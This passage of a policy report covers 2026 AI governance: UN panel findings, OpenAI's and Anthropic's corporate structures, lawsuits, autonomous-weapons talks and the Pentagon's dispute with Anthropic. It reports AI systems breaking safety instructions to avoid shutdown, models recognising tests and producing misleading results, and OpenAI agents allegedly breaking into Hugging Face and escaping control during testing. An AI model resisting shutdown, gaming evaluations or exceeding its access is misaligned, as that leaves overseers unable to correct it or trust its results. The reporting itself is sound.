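The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on July 1, less than five months after the vote. The panel found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. Government experts are badly placed to notice this because they mostly see only the test data that developers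 choose to share.

The panel's findings on human oversight agree with the experiments on automation bias. Putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". Regulators cannot yet measure oversight, and they lack clear expectations about when a person should intervene and whether that person can reverse what an AI agent has done. The panel would assign people mainly to tasks that are highly uncertain, that need ethical judgment or knowledge of the context, or that no program can check.

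The figures on concentration, all for 2025, come from outside researchers.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. At several steps, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, as ASML does in the machines that print the most advanced chips and Nvidia does in chip design. The computing figures omit clusters that their owners keep secret, and which models count as "notable" depends on the judgment of whoever compiles the list, but neither problem is likely to reverse so large a gap.

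The panel argues that countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. A country that relies on foreign models and data centres may "gain access to AI while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards.

Open weights give users more independence but, in the panel's comparison, cut the developer's ability to prevent misuse from "maximum but currently insufficient" to "almost none". The panel does not say which matters more. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

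The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Even so, scientists from the United States, China and Russia put their names to it, and it concludes that nobody can yet guarantee control of the most autonomous systems. No government had to accept that conclusion, but a diplomat who disputes it now has to contradict a panel that 117 states voted to appoint. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first full report is due in 2027.

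### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, expressed both halves of the principle in one sentence. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as wanting to turn AI into "a global public good that benefits all of humanity" with "meaningful human oversight". He hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference where states signed the UN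 Charter.

The meeting produced no charter. Its formal result was a summary by the co-chairs, which binds nobody. An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape who can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
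- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Human oversight had been part of the agenda but is not among the four. The earlier consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because governments set the forum's direction, sharing benefits is likely to get more attention than control.

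At a closed meeting later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the rules. Others found the discussion abstract. Participants also noted that the panel's members have three-year mandates, while the Assembly has so far scheduled only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

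### The fund for AI capacity

In the Global Digital Compact, states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* assigns this request to a lead office and gives it a deadline. Secretary-General Guterres's report, summarised in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, describes several options, all of which depend on voluntary funding. One is a Global Fund that could share costs with development banks and pay out grants as projects reach agreed targets. Others include bonds that raise money now, backed by donors' pledges to pay later, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

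At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Shanghai on July 17, he said he would soon present recommendations for it, so nearly two years after the Compact the fund was still a proposal and held no money. A related UN-supported network on AI capacity-building had gone a little further, with more than 20 countries, including China, having nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

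Even fully financed, the fund would be small compared with private spending. The panel's report cites a projection that five American technology companies will invest $770 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in about a day and a half. The fund could pay for training, language data and shared computers for small models, but it could not give developing countries a frontier model of their own.

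### Guterres's case for a say for everyone

Guterres argued throughout 2026 that everyone AI affects should have a say in how it develops. In New Delhi he said that AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". In Shanghai he said that a technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", and that every nation needed "a seat at the table". He wanted developing countries to be able to build AI with their own data and languages, and he wanted governments to test AI using common methods. He also asked that people keep control over "every life-and-death decision".

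His tone was darker at the General Assembly on September 22, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said humans were "increasingly handing over power to machines". He called for an international framework for managing AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about new dangers. Later that day, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

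The argument that people affected by AI should have a say in it is strong where harm crosses borders, since a country that had no part in building a dangerous system may still suffer from its failure. It is weaker as a description of what the UN can offer, because the UN represents governments, some of which give their own citizens little say. Taking part in UN talks also lets a state speak without giving it a way to change what a company or another state does. Large firms have a more direct route to influence. In July the ITU helped launch a commission on AI in which the heads of Nvidia and Amazon sit alongside presidents and prime ministers.

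### Building norms or buying consensus

People who follow the UN process disagree about whether non-binding texts like these achieve much. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called resolution 79/325 a "timely and substantive step". Later events partly support them. The panel promised in 2024 received its mandate in 2025 and was working in 2026. Human oversight, at first one item in a list, became a regular subject of the Dialogue. Non-binding language can also become law, as when the EU based its legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's.

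The opposing view is that states agreed, as they had in 2019, because the texts required nothing of them. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that civil society groups repeatedly criticised the Compact's design and that negotiations altered its wording. In its statement to the Geneva meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for commitments backed by money and measurable progress. The American record also fits this view. In February 2026 the United States voted against a panel with a staff and an assigned task, and within days endorsed a summit declaration that provided for neither.

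The two views are compatible, because states might not have agreed to a panel without vague wording. If the Compact had obliged states to license frontier models or share their chips, the countries that have them would probably have refused, and there would be no common scientific report. But people also need to be able to recognise when someone breaks a norm, and here the sceptics have the better case. Only the paragraph of resolution 78/265 on systems that cannot comply with human rights law comes close to making this possible, since a campaign group could argue that it covers a particular surveillance system.

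In terms of the control loop Chin and colleagues describe, the panel improves sensing, but the Dialogue cannot make decisions and no UN body can intervene in an AI system. The next Dialogue could change this slightly, because its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI, which would be a negotiated text rather than a summary. The results will go to the review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, where states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

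## Company promises to benefit humanity, and their tests in court

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the UN texts by writing a duty to the public into their legal structures. Between them they have done this in four ways, which differ mainly in who can go to court if the company breaks its promise.

### Four ways for a company to bind itself

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter, and the state's attorney general enforces this duty on the public's behalf. Donors usually cannot enforce it unless they attached conditions to their gifts. If the nonprofit controls a business, its directors can choose who runs that business.

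A capped-profit company limits how much each investor can earn, and anything above the limit goes to a charity. The cap is contractual, so the company and its investors can enforce it, but they can also renegotiate it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only stockholders can sue over this balance. To do so, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts also defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

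A purpose trust holds property for an aim rather than for named people. It lacks the beneficiaries who could sue the trustees of an ordinary trust, so the document that creates it normally specifies who may enforce it.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The state's attorney general and, in some cases, the nonprofit's own directors | The nonprofit and its directors |
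| Capped profit | The company and its investors | One another |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The company's directors |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | The trustees |

Customers and people harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary law for a broken contract or an injury, but they cannot use any of these devices to make a company benefit humanity.

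### OpenAI's changing structure

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit from 2015 until 2019, when it set up a capped-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Employees and investors objected, and he returned five days later. The board had the legal power to choose the company's leader, but the company could not operate without its staff and its investors' money. In terms of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, the board could decide and intervene but could not make the result last.

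In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. By late 2026 the foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5%.

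Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, which changed what the foundation could expect to earn. If the caps had hypothetically allowed investors $200 billion in total, the foundation would have received everything above that amount, ignoring other claims on the money, whereas its 26% stake now gives it 26% of the total.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
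|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

The foundation's stake is worth more than the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if AI makes one company extraordinarily rich, which is the case the cap was designed for. The foundation also received a warrant for additional shares, which pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years and could recover part of the difference.

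Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, let the deal go ahead on conditions. The main ones concern control:

- the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests;
- the foundation's safety committee can require precautions and can halt the release of a model;
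- OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised Bonta it would stay in California. A public official can try to enforce these conditions, which makes them firmer than the 2018 Charter, under which OpenAI judged its own compliance. But the foundation and the company had almost the same directors. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so most of the foundation's directors could still be supervising a company they helped run. The safety committee also depends on OpenAI's staff to find out what the company's models are doing.

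### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its founding promise himself. He sued in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. The federal case went to trial in spring 2026. Musk argued that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft risked having to pay the foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, replied that his donations had come without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

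On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

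Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, so the outcome depended on when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge had twice refused to end the case on this point because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

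Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He complained that he had lost "on a calendar technicality", in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The Next Web noted that it also left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI developer may challenge its conversion at all.

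The time limit matters beyond this case because companies usually abandon a mission gradually. Over six years, OpenAI added investors, then a close commercial partner, then ordinary shares. A donor may have nothing unlawful to sue over at the first step, and may be too late by the time the change is obvious. An attorney general can at least negotiate terms before a conversion, as Jennings and Bonta did.

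### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with no parent charity. Its lawyers added a purpose trust, whose special class of shares lets it elect directors. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, and later three, a majority, as the company reached certain dates or milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The five trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic designed the trust to keep them from having a financial interest in the company.

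The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The agreement does not give the public this right, although the trust exists for the public's benefit.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but generally has no vote on other matters. A single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors could not outvote the founders on these matters even if they bought every share on offer. On a board of seven, for example, the trust might choose four directors and the founders could choose the other three.

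This protects Anthropic from stockholders who want it to put profit first. It also gives seven people a great deal of power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The original design also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

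The stated role of Anthropic's trust is to choose directors, and it also advises the board and management. OpenAI's foundation has more direct power over safety because its committee can halt a particular model, but Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company they supervise. Neither arrangement has yet faced a public test in which safety would cost the company a large part of its revenue.

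### Two lawsuits in November 2026

People who have no standing under a company's own charter can try suing under general business law. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups claim that the companies' unlawful practices include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

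Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

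The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Under the statute, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, which may help the plaintiffs. They must also persuade a judge that building a dangerous technology is itself unlawful or unfair, and that one state court should decide whether five companies may continue their main business. If executives' warnings become evidence against their companies, other executives will have a reason to keep quiet about risks. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

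California's own case against OpenAI is narrower. Bonta sued the foundation and the company on November 16 because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He alleges violations of the same statute and public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

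Bonta wants court orders ending the alleged practices, surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents once against each defendant, the total would be about $265,000. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money for human control of AI, because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

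Bonta calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. OpenAI had no general duty to promise safety, but the state can sue over its statements if they misled the public about what it was doing, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. The case was at its earliest stage, and none of the allegations had been tested at trial.

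### Claims on profits and ownership

Other proposals would replace a promise to benefit humanity with a right to money. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits. The share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to world economic output, much as income tax rates rise with income. Signing early would cost a company little because it would probably never have to pay.

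A scale of this kind might require no payment on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If world output is $100 trillion, payments would start once profits passed $100 billion a year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year.

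| Annual profit | Payment under the clause |
|---|---|
| $7.4 billion | $0 |
| $120 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion |

The clause would therefore do nothing for people who cannot afford AI now. It would become useful if one company came to earn several per cent of the world's income, but by then the company might be powerful enough to resist, or might have moved its profits into a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a binding contract for this reason, but someone outside the company would still need the right and the means to sue.

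In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies that governments might consider if AI caused severe economic disruption. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but left its financing for policymakers and companies to discuss later. Neither company's proposal committed it to handing over shares.

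The amounts per person would be modest at first. A 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $100 billion, or about $290 for each American and $12 for each person on Earth. Limiting a fund to citizens of a country where AI companies are based would give each of them much more, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to benefit all of humanity.

Owning shares does not necessarily give the public control either. When the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A fund of this type would receive part of the profits, but managers would still decide what to build and whom to serve.

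### Whether competition spreads the benefits faster

AI companies argue that private capital pays for better models and that competition makes them cheap. OpenAI's founders had $1 billion in pledges in 2015, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing alone, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A charity probably could not have raised as much.

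Falling prices also support the argument. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips, smaller models and competition from open-weight models contributed. But those prices are for a fixed level of ability, and a hospital that needs the newest model still pays whatever its developer charges.

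Access has spread less evenly, and low prices don't help people without a reliable internet connection. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South.

Two antitrust lawsuits accuse AI companies of restricting competition. In the first, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a Texas jury is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). In the second, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI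 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Courts have not decided whether either accusation is true. The second case shows how competition law can work against safety, because subscribers may see an agreement to slow down for the sake of human control as a cartel.

Competition gives customers some control, because a hospital can threaten to leave a supplier that raises its price or makes its tool worse. The artist and researcher Anaïs Daly suggests in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) that public bodies publish, before signing an AI contract, who can use their data and who can suspend the system. A hospital could then choose a supplier partly on those terms. Its choice would give it little protection, however, if every good supplier had to obey the same foreign government.

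## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to use contract terms to limit what the US military could do with its AI, and the resulting dispute reached two federal courts in 2026. The terms mattered because no treaty or act of Congress had settled how much a person must decide when a weapon chooses its own targets.

### Judgment and control

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement comes from its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The department does not promise "meaningful human control", the standard Article 36 proposed in 2013. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the battlefield.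 They said a person can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

Pakistan's delegation distinguished judgment from control in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether an attack would harm too many civilians. Control is the ability to act on that decision by starting the attack, stopping it or changing its target. A commander who sends a drone beyond radio range for six hours may have judged the mission carefully, but she cannot call the drone back if a school bus drives into the area.

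| Weapon | Article 36's standard | The American directive |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed only if the crew understands the sensor and tightly limits where and how long it runs | Allowed without special senior review, because a crew supervises it and it defends the ship |
| A drone that searches a large area for six hours and destroys every radar it finds | Each separate attack needs a new human decision | Allowed if it passes senior review and a commander judges the mission appropriate |
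| A drone that picks out people in a city by their appearance | Not allowed without a human decision on each attack | No outright ban, though it needs the same review and the laws of war would forbid many uses |

The American reviews are a real check, since senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case. But the directive that requires the reviews is the department's own policy, and a secretary can rewrite it. Congress has required reports on changes to the directive and on deployments of autonomous weapons, but these inform legislators without limiting what the military can do.

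### The weakened UN text of September 2026

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have called for further action on autonomous weapons. An Austrian-led resolution won 164 votes in committee in 2023, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Assembly passed another by 166 to 3 in December 2024 and a third by 164 to 6 a year later. The United States supported the first two but voted against the third. The third resolution called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish a set of draft elements "with a view to future negotiation".

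The convention's expert group, which had produced the eleven principles of 2019, did the drafting. It met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had already replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the draft also listed measures that would have made the phrase more specific, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon could operate.

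The group adopted its final report by consensus early on September 5, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down", partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
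| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | States should limit it | Deleted |
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | A ban on using the weapon | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | States should ensure them | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them "due regard" | Deleted |

In the new word order, "human" no longer describes "control". Portugal, Pakistan and other states feared that the phrase could then cover control by a machine without human involvement, 한겨레21 reports.

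Israel opposed the draft clause banning weapons with unforeseeable effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available before an attack, and that surprises are common in war. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the clause put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Austria pointed out that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection. If the clause only restated the law, keeping it would have burdened law-abiding armies little, and weapons reviewers would have known what to check.

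The dispute over explainability was more technical. An AI system trained to recognise fighters with rifles may have learned to look for people carrying long thin objects, and could then attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability as recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The final report contains none of the four terms, so it gives investigators less to rely on after a mistaken attack.

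The fairly broad definition of an autonomous weapon survived. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without its operator intervening. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished two cases. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets. The definition applies if they choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack.

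In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds the definition harder to apply to a network. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. One sensor might find a target, a distant computer confirm it and the nearest launcher fire. The weapon's parts could therefore change from one attack to the next, and a state might have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

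The report is not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia called human control an important part of complying with the law, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods".

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the report. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president had renewed their call for binding rules, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

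Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the wording changed over the last two days of talks. On Friday a proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

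The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The decision obliges members to continue talks, but Russia or the United States can still veto a protocol.

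Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules must pursue them outside this convention. States did so when they agreed on treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without waiting for the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard and put political pressure on states outside it, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons.

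### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Unlike most texts on human control, the Lima statement specifies which decision a person must control. It does not require either country to give up a weapon.

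However, AI may already have shaped what a leader believes before the leader decides whether to launch. Software might report an incoming attack, estimate how many missiles will arrive and rank the possible responses. A president with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information could accept the software's assessment and still comply with the statement's wording. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest this is a serious danger.

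The statement is a political commitment with no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. In December 2024, Congress wrote into law a related policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that people take deliberate action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though nuclear-armed states including the United States and Russia opposed it. Those governments evidently find a pledge about the final decision more acceptable than outside attention to the systems that inform it.

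### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The legal blog Notice & Comment recounts that Anthropic restricted two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of American citizens, and declined to remove either restriction. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

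Anthropic demanded assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore less about the military's plans than about who could rule those uses out.

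Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He said that fully autonomous weapons might be necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he pointed to a gap in the law that lets agencies buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of a person's life, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled this out.

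On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly barred Anthropic from federal work. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The published part allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only an appropriate level of human judgment, so this clause may forbid very little, and the Pentagon can change the policy. OpenAI argued that it had further protection because its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons.

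### Two designations and two court rulings

In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that Congress wrote to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

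| | First statute: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Second statute: 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation during the case | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside as unconstitutional retaliation | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

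In its April order, the D.C. Circuit (2026) weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government had to try less intrusive measures, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer said that if the model did not meet its needs, the government could decline to buy it.

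Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in California supported Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech. In September, the appeals court majority found that the department had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models created such a risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the rulings concern separate designations, Anthropic's victory in California did not cancel the designation the appeals court upheld.

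The government's concern about influence had some basis, since a supplier trains the model and decides what it will refuse to do. But this is true of every AI supplier. Anthropic also told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a model the military was already running. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described the threats Congress had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

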